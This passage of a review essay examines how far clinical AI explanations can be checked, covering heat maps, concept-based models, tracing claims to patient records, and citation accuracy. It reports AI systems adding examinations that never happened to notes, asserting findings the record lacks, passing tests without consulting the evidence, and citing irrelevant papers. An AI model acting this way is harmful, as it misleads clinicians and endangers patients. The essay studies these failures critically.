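*Multimodal spatiotemporal graph convolutional attention network for dynamic risk stratification* shows a real display of this kind, for a 34-year-old woman in rehabilitation with a muscle disease. Its four rows cover physiological measurements, laboratory results, clinical notes and functional assessments, and it has a column for each of 12 weeks. The weight shifts from the physiological measurements to the functional assessments as she recovers, which clinicians found reasonable. But that shift would be reasonable for almost any recovering patient, and the display doesn't include any of her measurements. Twelve rehabilitation specialists rated 100 such displays and gave them an average of 3.82 out of 5 for clinical relevance and 3.54 for whether they could act on them. They also noted that the displays sometimes emphasised unexpected data for no clear clinical reason.

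Researchers dispute whether attention weights describe the model correctly. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found very different sets of weights that led to the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and that the alternative weights did poorly in a simple test. For a doctor with one patient, how precisely an explanation points to the source text matters as much as this dispute. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) uses attention weights to match each sentence of a clinical summary to particular sentences in the source document. The doctor can compare those sentences with the summary even if the weights don't describe the model correctly.

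### A location is not a finding

*Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how doctors interpret a scan. Doctors first locate the important features and identify what is abnormal about them, then reason from those features to a diagnosis. A heat map at best shows where the features are, so the doctor still has to work out what is abnormal about them.

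A more accurate map doesn't remove this problem. *MedicalPatchNet* presents a chest X-ray model that scores each small square of the image separately and then averages the scores. Each square's contribution is therefore known exactly, without an approximation such as Grad-CAM, but the doctor still has to guess what in the square raised the score.

Surgeons made similar complaints to Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*. The researchers showed 47 neurosurgeons a still image from an operation on the pituitary gland, on which an AI system had outlined the anatomy, with five kinds of added explanation. The surgeons rated each kind on five questions:

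| Explanation | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Map of how certain the AI is at each point | 4.18 |
| Certainty score for each structure | 4.08 |
| Score for similarity to the training images | 3.80 |
| Two similar training images | 3.68 |
| Heat map | 3.62 |

One surgeon objected that "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident". Others pointed out that the heat map highlighted the most obvious structures instead of the areas between them, where a mistake is most dangerous. When the surgeons ranked the options, they did not significantly prefer the heat map to the outlines alone.

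The survey measured only preference, on one image, and the researchers had drawn the explanations by hand instead of calculating them. The heat map was not rated significantly lower than the two similarity-based explanations. A certainty figure is still the model's own estimate, and high ratings from surgeons do not verify it.

### How often heat maps mark the right place

A doctor can at least check whether the red area contains something abnormal. Published results on this range from dismal to excellent.

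*Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues, 2025) tested heat maps on breast MRI, chest CT and knee MRI. Each scan has many slices, so a map has to mark the right slice as well as the right spot. A radiologist with five years' experience judged 150 randomly chosen maps from each of two networks, without knowing which network they came from. Grad-CAM maps from a conventional network marked the slice with the lesion in 37 of the 150 cases and the core of the lesion in none. Maps from a newer network's attention weights marked the right slice in 136 cases and the core in 57.

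On the chest scans, the conventional network had to tell malignant lung nodules from benign ones. It gave a randomly chosen malignant nodule a higher score than a benign one about 92% of the time, but only 14 of its 50 chest maps marked the right slice. A doctor who used the maps to check the network's diagnoses would have rejected many that were correct.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the opposite. It compares Grad-CAM maps for 912 lung CT images with outlines drawn by radiologists. The average overlap was 0.72 on the usual measure, which divides the area the two regions share by the total area they cover together, so 1 is a perfect match. In 91% of cases, the hottest point of the map lay inside the lesion. Three radiologists read the images first without the maps and then with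 them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%.

The rise in accuracy is weak evidence for the maps, because the radiologists had already seen every image once when they read it with a map. *Vision–Language Models in Ultrasound Imaging* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 32 studies, rated one study at high risk of bias for using this fixed order. The AI made only seven errors on its 912 test images, so a map that revealed the AI's answer would have helped even if it marked the wrong place. If the radiologists read those test images, they saw scans from only 24 patients, and half of the images were from patients without cancer, where it is hard to say what a map should have overlapped with.

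Several differences between the studies could account for the conflicting results:

- The task differed. Each of Nady and colleagues' images was a single slice, so their maps never had to find the right one.
- The standards differed. Marking the core of a lesion is a stricter test than placing one point somewhere inside it, and a map can do well by one measure and badly by another. In *LENS*, which tested a mammography model, the hottest point fell inside a marked abnormality 73.1% of the time, but the average overlap was only 0.245.
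- The networks differed, and even identical designs can disagree. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* trained the same chest X-ray models five times with different random starting values, and the overlap with experts' markings varied substantially.
- Some studies leave out the model's mistakes. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians found that 95% of 100 chest X-ray maps matched the expected region fully or partly, but all 100 came from X-rays that the model had classified correctly.

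Leaving out the model's mistakes matters most, because a doctor needs to know whether heat maps look less plausible when the model is wrong. Jin and colleagues included this in their five criteria for explanations in medicine, which should be understandable without technical knowledge, relevant to clinical reasoning, true to the model's decision process, more plausible for right answers than for wrong ones, and quick to calculate. They developed the criteria partly from a study with 30 neurosurgeons, then tested 16 heat-map methods on two tasks in which doctors have to compare several types of scan. The methods were understandable and partly relevant to clinical reasoning, but they failed to reflect the model's decision process accurately or to produce more plausible maps for right answers than for wrong ones.

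The results in *LENS* are more encouraging on the last point, because the map did carry information about whether to believe the model's answer. The hottest point fell inside an abnormality in 86.5% of the mammograms that the model classified correctly and in 36.5% of those it got wrong. The model was right on 140 of the 193 mammograms, or 73%. Bayes' rule combines that figure with the two pass rates to give the chance that an answer was right, which was about 86% when the map hit an abnormality and about 36% when it missed.

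However, every mammogram in this test contained an abnormality that a radiologist had already marked. Doctors need the map less when they already know where the abnormality is, and the results don't show what the maps look like when the model wrongly flags a healthy breast.

### The "false hope" argument

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, the best-known criticism of these methods, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanations can't support decisions about individual patients. One of their examples is a heat map for pneumonia on a chest X-ray. A doctor can't tell from the hottest area whether the network responded to a cloudy patch of lung, the border of the heart, or a texture that no human would use. The doctor then relies on intuition and tends to assume that the network responded to what a doctor would have looked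 for.

Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that developers should validate models rigorously, on their own data and elsewhere, and that regulators should not make explanations a condition of use. They think explanations can help people study how a model behaves over many cases. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

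Cinà, Röber and colleagues reply in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025) that the argument applies mainly to images. Unlike a single pixel, a field in a patient's record means something by itself. If an explanation singles out glucose, the doctor can consider whether that makes sense. This distinction is fair, but the doctor still learns only which field, such as lactate, contributed most.

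Cinà and colleagues also call validation versus explanation a false choice. Thorough validation should be standard in any case, and explanations can help developers discard an implausible model before an expensive trial. Critics often point out that doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody understands. Cinà and colleagues answer that medicine demands more understanding of some tools than of others. For example, only specialists may operate X-ray machines.

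*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) argues instead that heat maps and similar methods can be useful even though they only approximate what the model does. People also rely on human experts' explanations, even though these don't reproduce the processes in the experts' brains. The paper cites an experiment in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions with AI and heat maps than with AI alone.

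The comparison with human experts overlooks that a colleague who says "there is fluid in the left angle" has named a finding that a second doctor can look for, however the colleague arrived at it. A heat map doesn't name a finding. The case for validation also doesn't rule out explanations in general, since validation can't show which of a good system's outputs are wrong. Ghassemi and colleagues' objection is strongest against explanations that leave the finding unstated and much weaker against those that name one.

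Researchers still disagree about whether it is ethical to use medical AI that can't explain its outputs. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* reviewed 44 papers on the question, of which 27 argued that explanations are not required and 17 argued that they are.

### Explanations that name a sign and its place

A concept-based model first estimates whether certain named signs are present and then calculates its output from those estimates alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, who described the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), applied it to the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays. The first part of the model estimates signs such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The second part turns those estimates into a grade:

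signs = g(image), and grade = f(signs)

This separates two of the checks that a heat map combines. A radiologist can look for the bone spurs on the film (the truth check) and then ask whether spurs of that size justify the grade (the support check). If the model has wrongly reported a spur, the radiologist can correct the estimate and see how the grade changes.

The design requires people to label the signs in thousands of training images, and the model's output can't include a sign that isn't on its list. An estimate labelled "bone spurs" may also depend on something else in the image, and a doctor can't rule that out by looking at the film.

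*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda et al., 2024) describes a system that tells melanomas from harmless moles in magnified photographs of the skin. The system names the characteristics behind its answer, in terms dermatologists use, and marks where in the lesion each one appears. Its explanations largely agreed with the dermatologists' own. They also made the dermatologists more confident and more trusting, but not significantly more accurate than when they used the same AI without explanations.

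An expert can detect some errors in an explanation that names a feature and marks where it is. If the system marks an area and reports thick, branching lines there, a dermatologist can find that the lines are absent or are somewhere else. A red patch over the same area would be compatible with either finding, because it doesn't say which feature the system detected.

Report-writing systems apply the same idea to whole sentences. In *MAIRA-2* (2024), Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues trained a model to write chest X-ray reports as a list of findings, each with a box on the image where appropriate. The reader can compare each boxed finding with that part of the image.

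Most systems link words and images more loosely than this. Tang and colleagues distinguish four levels of linking in ultrasound: a text to the whole examination, a sentence to one frame or view, a phrase to a region, and a phrase to individual pixels. At the first level, the report may mention a lesion that isn't visible in the frame on the screen, so the reader has to search the examination for it. Tang and colleagues place a system at one of the two finest levels only if its developers trained or tested the link directly, and they don't accept a display of attention weights as proof. They also point out that the training of report-writing systems rewards wording that matches a human report but doesn't directly penalise a plausible finding that is absent from the image.

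Recent tests of such links mostly measure location. In *Multi-Caption Guided Weakly Supervised Disease Localization on Medical Cancer Images*, published in October 2026, a system that used captions to find cancers reached an average overlap of 0.89 with regions that four radiologists marked on 100 images. That is far better than most heat maps, but a box can enclose the right lesion while the attached sentence gets its size, shape or type wrong. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend that experts also judge whether each generated statement is true. They rated the risk of bias as low in only two of the 32 studies they reviewed and unclear in 28, often because the papers didn't establish that the test and training images came from different patients.

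## How can a claim be traced to the patient's record?

A hospital record is mostly dated notes, measurements and orders, so a doctor can often look up exactly what a written reason refers to. To trace an explanation, a person or a program splits it into claims that each state a single fact, links each claim to a place in the record, retrieves the passage or value there, and judges whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *FactEHR*, call the splitting "fact decomposition", and language models now do most of it.

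### One sentence, five claims

Suppose a language model writes this sentence for a discharge summary, which sums up a hospital stay: "CT on 12 March showed no clot in the lungs, and the patient, who has no history of bleeding, started apixaban for atrial fibrillation." Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. Apixaban prevents clots but makes bleeding more likely. The sentence and the record below are invented.

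| Atomic claim | Pointer | What is there | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient had a CT scan on 12 March | Radiology report, heading | Ordered 12 March, scanned 14 March | Contradicted |
| The scan showed no clot in the lungs | Radiology report, conclusion | "No pulmonary embolism" | Supported |
| The patient has no history of bleeding | Admission note, past illnesses | Diabetes and high blood pressure; nothing about bleeding | Impossible to verify |
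| The patient started apixaban | Drug chart, 15 March, 18:00 | First dose given | Supported |
| The apixaban was for atrial fibrillation | Cardiology note, 15 March | "Start apixaban for AF" | Supported |

Only the date is wrong, so it would be a mistake to mark the whole sentence either right or wrong. Splitting the sentence into separate claims lets a doctor correct the date and keep the rest. The model confused the order for the scan with the scan itself, a mistake common enough that *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the shortcuts it penalises in AI systems.

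Only one of the two negative findings can be traced to the record. A radiologist looked for a clot and recorded that there was none. Nobody recorded anything about bleeding, so the admission note would look the same whether the patient had never bled or nobody had asked.

Checking a claim against the record requires rules for borderline cases. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) gives a language model instructions for comparing claims with a summary by the patient's own clinician. Certainty counts as part of the claim, so if the radiologist had written "clot unlikely", the claim "no clot" would count as contradicted. The model may not use medical knowledge to fill gaps, and a plausible claim that the summary doesn't mention counts as "not addressed". Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, instead put contradicted and partly supported claims into one category,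 so percentages from different systems are hard to compare.

A claim that a checker cannot verify may still be true. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) points out that the claim may be a reasonable inference, or that the evidence may be in a document the checker never received.

The splitting can also go wrong. One sentence given to Chung and colleagues' model listed several tests, including an ultrasound scan of the heart, and then several conditions they had ruled out, including an infection around the eye. The model produced the nonsensical claim that the heart scan showed no eye infection.

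### Precision and coverage

CliniCARE-Bench is a set of 750 questions about the records of real, anonymised patients from one academic medical centre. One type of question asks whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan. An AI system searches the record, answers yes, no or one of two kinds of "cannot tell", and writes a report with citations. Because software logs every search, Chatrath and colleagues can compare the citations with what the system retrieved. Three of their measures are:

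record-level precision = cited record identifiers that the system really retrieved ÷ all cited record identifiers

claim-level precision = claims that their cited evidence supports ÷ all claims

coverage = required findings that the report addresses ÷ all required findings

An identifier is the number of a patient, an admission or a note. Each type of question has its own list of four to eleven required findings. For the kidney question, the list includes every relevant blood result, whether the patient is on dialysis, and when the scan took place.

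The apixaban sentence cites four documents, all real and retrieved, so its record-level precision is 100%. Three of its five claims are supported, so its claim-level precision is 60%. Suppose that judging the prescription requires five findings: the reason for the drug and the patient's age, weight, kidney function and other medicines. The sentence gives only the reason, so its coverage is 20%.

Deleting the two faulty claims would raise claim-level precision to 100% and leave coverage at 20%. A system can therefore get perfect precision by making very few claims.

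The results for 16 AI systems follow the same pattern:

| Measure | Lowest system | Highest system |
|---|---|---|
| Record-level precision | 98.5% | 100% |
| Claim-level precision | 86.9% | 97.1% |
| Coverage of required findings | 60.4% | 84.3% |

Systems now almost never invent record numbers, so testing for invented ones no longer separates good systems from bad ones. Among the claims that failed, there were three to five unverifiable claims for every contradicted one. When the systems made errors, they mostly claimed more than their evidence supported and seldom misread it. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest claim-level precision but covered only 76.8%, while Claude Opus 5 had the highest coverage and a claim-level precision of 88.4%. Systems with higher claim-level precision did not reach more correct verdicts.

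*CliniCIRCA* (2026) found a similar gap in 52 summaries of mental-health records. All 52 got the top grade for faithfulness to the source, and together they contained five distorted claims. But they put 257 events, about 4% of the total, at the wrong time and left out roughly half of the medical concepts in the source. Summaries are supposed to leave things out, so that last figure doesn't show how many of the omissions matter. A list of required findings, like the one in CliniCARE-Bench, makes coverage easier to interpret.

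### Fixed rules as the judge

If the evidence is in a strict enough format, software can check a claim without a language model. *Evidence-Bound Reasoning* (Miteva and Nisheva-Pavlova, 2026) describes such a system for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A model estimates from MRI scans whether the MGMT gene is chemically silenced in the tumour, which affects how well chemotherapy works. The five measurements that contributed most to each estimate go into an "evidence ledger". Each numbered entry records the patient, the type of scan, the region of the tumour, the exact measurement, its level (low, moderate or high) and its contribution to the estimate. The ledger has 1,655 entries for 331 patients.

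A language model translates a written explanation into the same fields the ledger uses. Fixed rules then compare each field with the numbered entry. They also reject any claim that presents the model's estimate as a confirmed test result or a correlation as a cause.

The researchers tested the rules on 6,620 claims, a quarter of them correct and the rest with one, two or three planted errors. The rules found every planted error and flagged nothing else. This mainly shows that the program works as designed, since software that compares fields should catch such errors. Translating free prose into fields is harder. GPT-5.6 Sol did it perfectly for 72 claims in 24 short texts, but the researchers had written those texts in a regular style.

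The ledger marks the 45 entries that had no measured value as "MISSING" instead of assigning them a level, so a reader can look up an entry even when its value is missing.

But a claim can match the ledger and still mislead. A measurement is "high" if it is above the cutoff for the top quarter of 611 patients at the University of Pennsylvania. The 331 patients came from other hospitals. When the researchers recalculated the thresholds from those patients, a typical measurement of the tumour's shape kept its level in 92% of them, compared with only 25% for a typical measurement of brightness. Brightness measurements made up more than a fifth of the ledger. Doctors also can't confirm most of these measurements by eye, so they have to rely on the software that calculated them. And the model's estimates were close to guesswork, even though every claim about them could be checked.

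### Facts and assumptions in trial matching

Clinical trials have long lists of entry requirements, and patients' records rarely cover all of them. VERDICT, a system that *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents, decides whether a patient qualifies for a trial. A language model breaks the requirements into the smallest conditions that can be checked, links each to its source text, and looks for evidence in the patient's record. Each condition then gets one of three labels:

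- *Observed* means that evidence in the record settles it.
- *Imputed* means that the record has no value and a stated policy supplies one, for example by treating a disease that nobody mentions as absent.
- *Unresolved* means that neither the record nor a policy settles it.

A logic program uses these values to determine whether the patient qualifies, so the reader can see which parts of the decision are facts about the patient and which are assumptions.

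A clinician compared VERDICT's explanations with those of two systems that rely on a language model throughout, without knowing which system had written each one. Each comparison covered 16 patient-trial pairs. The clinician also rated, from 1 to 5, how well each explanation could be traced to the chart.

| Other system | Preferred VERDICT | Tie | Preferred the other | Traceability, VERDICT | Traceability, other |
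|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSPM | 13 | 3 | 0 | 5.00 | 4.25 |
| LLMMatch | 11 | 2 | 3 | 4.81 | 3.88 |

The researchers balanced each sample so that VERDICT alone was right in four of the 16 pairs and its rival alone was right in another four. VERDICT's higher accuracy therefore can't explain the preference. However, 16 pairs is a small sample, the patient records were synthetic and unusually short, and the researchers had built LLMMatch themselves. A declared assumption also counts as a source in the traceability rating, so a perfect 5 doesn't mean that the record contained evidence for every claim.

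Missing evidence also caused most of VERDICT's errors. In a separate test on 363 pairs, its decision differed from the reference answer in 59. The researchers traced 31 of these to cases where VERDICT and the people who wrote the reference answers made different assumptions about information missing from the record. Only ten came from misread text.

### A language model as the judge

Because ordinary clinical notes aren't divided into numbered fields, Chung and colleagues' system, VeriFact, uses a language model as the judge. VeriFact splits both the summary and the patient's notes into short statements. For each statement in the summary, it retrieves from the notes up to 50 statements that are close in meaning or wording, and passes them to the judge with the type and time of each note.

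In one example, a language model summarised the hospital stay of a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact found support for 27 of the summary's 30 claims. It rejected the claim that he was put on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, since the tube was for a procedure, according to the nursing notes. This error is easy to miss when reading quickly because he did have a breathing tube. VeriFact also found no mention in the record of the vomiting that the summary reported.

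To test the system, three clinicians judged each of 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' stays. The work took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per judgement. At that rate, checking the 30 claims in the example would take more than an hour. Few doctors could do that for every patient, so software has to do much of the checking, or exact pointers have to make it much faster.

VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' consensus on 88.8% of atomic claims from summaries written by a language model. Individual clinicians agreed with one another on 88.5%, and Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact performs about as well as a clinician. The comparison favors VeriFact, because agreeing with a consensus is easier than agreeing with another individual. If clinicians make mistakes independently, two clinicians who each match the consensus 94% of the time will agree with each other only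 about 88% of the time. VeriFact is therefore probably somewhat less reliable than a typical clinician on atomic claims. On whole sentences, it matched the consensus 92.7% of the time, and the same rough calculation gives about 92% for a typical clinician's agreement with the consensus.

The clinicians agreed much less about doubtful claims. For atomic claims in these summaries that at least one of them had marked as not supported, agreement was 34%. Selecting claims this way automatically lowers the figure, but these are the claims a check is supposed to catch.

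### Marked passages for billing codes

American hospitals bill insurers with a code for each diagnosis and procedure, and software that suggests codes has to show the text that justifies them. To test such software, Cheng, Jafari and colleagues had professional coders mark the supporting passages in patients' charts (*MDACE*, 2023). One team coded 302 charts under the rules for inpatient bills and marked sufficient evidence for each code, usually stopping at the first good passage. Another team coded 52 charts under the rules for doctors' fees and marked all the evidence.

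The first team marked about 1.2 passages per code and the second about 3.4. Many diagnoses evidently appear in several places, so software that points to a different passage from the coder's isn't necessarily wrong. The coders also differed from each other. When two members of each team independently marked the same three charts, their agreement was 0.53 in the inpatient team and 0.24 in the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This was partly because they had marked the same or similar evidence in different places. After they discussed their differences, agreement rose to 0.97 and 0.96.

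The inpatient team confirmed only 45% of the codes that the hospital had assigned. The other 55% weren't necessarily wrong, because more than a third of the charts lacked notes on operations and the coding rules had changed. *Code Like Humans* (2025) nevertheless cites doubts about the original codes as a reason for testing its coding system on MDACE.

*The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) reports that the passages average about two tokens (words or pieces of words). Passages this short are quick to read, but the reader also needs the surrounding line, because "pneumonia" could come from "no sign of pneumonia".

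*From Documents to Spans* (2026) trains a language model to extract passages from the patient's record before it assigns codes. GPT-5.1 then compares these passages with the ones coders marked, and counts them as a match if they clearly refer to the same finding, even in different words. This is fairer than requiring identical text, but it measures whether the model agrees with a coder. A passage can justify a code even if the coder marked a different passage.

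### When the record is wrong

Tracing compares a claim with the record, so it can't reveal an error in the record. VeriFact treats everything in the notes as true. Chung and colleagues warn that mistakes enter records through misdiagnosis, miscommunication and the copying of outdated text, and remain in old notes after a doctor corrects them in a new one. Copying also makes an error look well supported, because five copies of one mistaken sentence resemble five independent observations.

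Outdated facts are particularly hard to notice. McInerney, Flynn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*, had a language model write short pieces of evidence from the notes of intensive-care patients. A clinician checked 42 of them against the source and found five wholly or partly made up. One listed a bleeding lesion in the colon, although according to the source the patient no longer had it. Clinicians who had read the charts beforehand remembered seeing some of the made-up evidence there, probably because it had once been true.

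AI systems now also write parts of the record. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three commercial products that draft notes from recorded consultations. Two of the three added physical examinations to the notes of telephone calls, where no physical examination was possible. If a doctor signs such a note, a later AI explanation could cite the examination and pass every step of the tracing procedure. Only the recording, the patient or the doctor's memory could expose the error.

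### Findings that leave no passage

An explanation can't cite a line of the record to show that something is absent from it, but it can state which notes and dates the system searched and what it searched for, so that a doctor can repeat the search. CliniCARE-Bench accepts such a search as evidence and gives a system credit for consulting a source even if a correct search of it finds nothing.

When a search of the patient's record finds nothing, it shows only that nobody recorded the finding. One case in CliniCARE-Bench concerns a patient with liver disease and fluid in the abdomen. The answer depended partly on whether the fluid was infected, but the record did not show that anyone had taken a sample, so the right answer was that the data were lacking. Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer anyway, and seven of them stated that infection had been ruled out.

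An AI system can also make the right decision without looking at the evidence for it. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) examined 587 runs in which AI agents had passed an automatic test of clinical tasks. In nine of them, the agent was right not to order anything but had never retrieved the laboratory result needed to justify that decision.

Omissions are harder still to check, because an explanation that leaves out an important fact contains no claim to trace. Fox and colleagues removed, added or altered one fact in accurate consultation notes, then asked language models to score the notes against the transcript. The models scored the flawed note below the accurate one in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when one was missing, where guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions didn't help much. Having the model list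 the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note did help, but the better of two versions of this method still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so this weakness may be specific to AI judges.

### When the checker is wrong

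A doctor who accepts a language model's judgement of a claim is again relying on a model. In CliniCARE-Bench, GPT-5.5 alone decided whether claims were supported and whether reports addressed the required findings, although it was also one of the systems under test. When it graded 200 reports twice, it gave the same answer to 97.9% of the questions about required findings. Consistent grading can still be wrong, because a model that misinterprets a medical term will make the same mistake both times. There is no obvious sign that GPT-5.5 favoured its own reports, since it ranked fourth of the five OpenAI systems for claim-level precision. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that only repeating the grading with an independent judge would settle the question.

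Combining different kinds of checkers seems to catch more errors. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, fixed rules caught 71% of the errors that the researchers had planted in AI agents' work, a majority vote of language models caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, so the figures could be lower in a hospital.

A verdict is also safer if doctors can see the passages it is based on. For the man with the breathing tube, VeriFact's output includes the nursing notes and their times, so a doctor who doubts the verdict can read them and decide why he needed the tube.

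## Do the papers and court cases that models cite support what they say?

Many AI explanations refer to sources outside the file, such as medical papers, guidelines and court judgments. Such a citation is a pointer, like the time on a laboratory result, but following it takes more work. A judgment may be dozens of pages long, and the court may describe an argument on one page only to reject it on the next. Checking a citation takes four steps:

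| Step | Example of a failure | What can find it |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | The case is invented | A database lookup |
| It contains the statement | The rule has no such paragraph | A text search for exact quotations; reading for paraphrases |
| The statement supports the claim | The court held the opposite | An expert who reads the source; a language model can screen |
| The source is still good | A journal has retracted the paper, or a higher court has overruled the decision | A register of retractions or overruled cases, plus an expert for partial or indirect changes |

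*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) gives lawyers a similar list. Its publisher, the US charity Free Law Project, runs a free tool that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database. Hicks points out that the tool can confirm that a case exists but not that it supports the argument. For the last step, lawyers use a citator, a database of decisions that later courts have overturned or weakened.

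Some failures don't fit into one step. In *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about a urological condition, two reviewers allowed for links that led to the wrong source but the right information. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds the question of whether a source's date, design and population suit the reader's purpose. For example, a good trial in adults may support a claim about a drug but be a poor basis for treating a child.

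### How well sources support medical answers

The largest test of medical citations is Wu, Wu and colleagues' *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025). Their program, SourceCheckup, covers the first three steps. According to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, it generates questions like those people post on medical forums and collects a model's answers and sources. It then splits each answer into single statements and checks each one against the sources. The published test covered seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 statement-source pairs.

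Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited, and the sources contradicted some of them. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement.

In an earlier version, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), models without web access gave working links only 40% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 with search didn't invent links, but nearly half of its answers still included something that the linked pages didn't support.

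A language model judged whether the sources supported the statements, and it agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. That is good agreement, but the headline figures could still be off. If the model wrongly rejected 12% of supported statements and wrongly accepted 12% of unsupported ones, a measured rate of 30% unsupported would mean a true rate of about 24%.

Unless most answers were very short, the figures for GPT-4o also suggest that unsupported statements cluster in some answers. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of being supported, only about 17% of answers with five statements would be fully supported, but slightly more than half of GPT-4o's answers were. A reader who finds one bad citation therefore has good reason to check the rest of the answer.

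These scores come from old models. The earlier version, for example, tested Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro, which their makers replaced long ago. According to Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report on Stanford research, the newest models hardly ever cite works that don't exist. The systems in CliniCARE-Bench likewise hardly ever cited record numbers that don't exist, but they still made some claims that their evidence didn't support.

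### Real papers about the wrong disease

A source can exist and have nothing to do with the claim. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) gave language models 36 scenarios about rare nerve and muscle diseases that doctors easily confuse. The models answered from memory, without searching. When nobody asked for citations, none of the four models tested gave a relevant number from PubMed, the main index of medical papers. The researchers then told three models to cite a PubMed number for every claim:

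| Model | Numbers cited | Relevant paper | Paper in an unrelated field | No such paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 577 | 15.3% | 78.9% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 415 | 11.8% | 79.8% | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 163 | 10.4% | 82.8% | 6.7% |

PubMed numbers its entries in one long series, so most made-up numbers of the right size belong to some paper. Checking that a number exists therefore catches few wrong citations. For Claude Opus 4.6, this check would have rejected 34 of 577 numbers and raised the share of relevant papers only from 15.3% to 16.2%. Comparing each paper's title with the claim would have exposed most of the errors.

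The researchers counted a paper as relevant if its title contained any of 30 disease terms. This method could miss a useful paper with a general title, and it doesn't test whether a relevant paper supports the claim. The results are also weak evidence about assistants that search before they answer. Ahmed and colleagues cite one such system, DeepRare, whose references doctors rated as 95.4% accurate.

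The paper's own system, HEG-TKG, stores facts extracted from papers and reference works, each with its source. GPT-4.1 then writes an answer from the stored facts related to the question. As expected, all 203 PubMed numbers in its answers were real and relevant, since the software supplies the numbers.

The system did less well on whether the papers it cited supported its claims. GPT-4.1 compared 200 claims with the summaries of the cited papers. It judged that two claims contradicted the summary, 53% followed directly from it, and 46% were on the same topic but weren't stated in it. The paper's headline figure of 99% "claim-support agreement" counts both of the last two groups as supported. Some of the 46% may well have support in the full text, which GPT-4.1 didn't read.

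Ahmed and colleagues conclude that traceable answers require a structured store of facts, because a version of GPT-4.1 that received passages from much the same sources produced no verifiable citations. But those passages came without PubMed numbers, so the model had none to copy. The comparison can't separate the benefit of the structure from that of attaching a number to each passage.

### What three neurologists thought

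Three neurologists at one German hospital rated answers from HEG-TKG and from GPT-4.1 alone, without labels to show which was which. One of the five ratings, from 1 to 5, was for how well the reader could trace the claims to published sources:

| Neurologist | Answers rated (GPT-4.1 / HEG-TKG) | GPT-4.1 alone | HEG-TKG | Difference | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior neurologist | 17 / 18 | 2.35 | 4.00 | +1.65 | 1.79 |
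| First-year trainee | 36 / 36 | 3.03 | 3.69 | +0.67 | 0.72 |
| Neuromuscular specialist | 6 / 5 | 2.50 | 3.80 | +1.30 | 2.57 |

Cohen's d is the difference divided by the typical spread of the ratings, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. All three differences were statistically significant, but the ratings for safety and completeness did not differ significantly. The trainee gave HEG-TKG the smallest advantage, partly because it cited sources for facts that specialists know by heart.

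There were only three raters, and the largest effect comes from only 11 answers. The specialist who rated the answers had also helped write many of the scenarios. The blinding was probably weak too, since answers from GPT-4.1 alone had almost no PubMed numbers and were easy to tell apart. Most importantly, the neurologists never rated the answers full of real but irrelevant papers, so nobody knows whether they would have noticed the irrelevance.

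Language models did not detect missing citations. Three smaller models rated the same kind of answers for verifiability and gave GPT-4.1 alone 4.34 out of 5 and HEG-TKG 4.59. When the models were given the results of a PubMed lookup, their score for GPT-4.1 alone fell to 1.38, while their score for HEG-TKG barely changed. Like a person, a model evidently needs to look up citations, or be given the results, to judge them.

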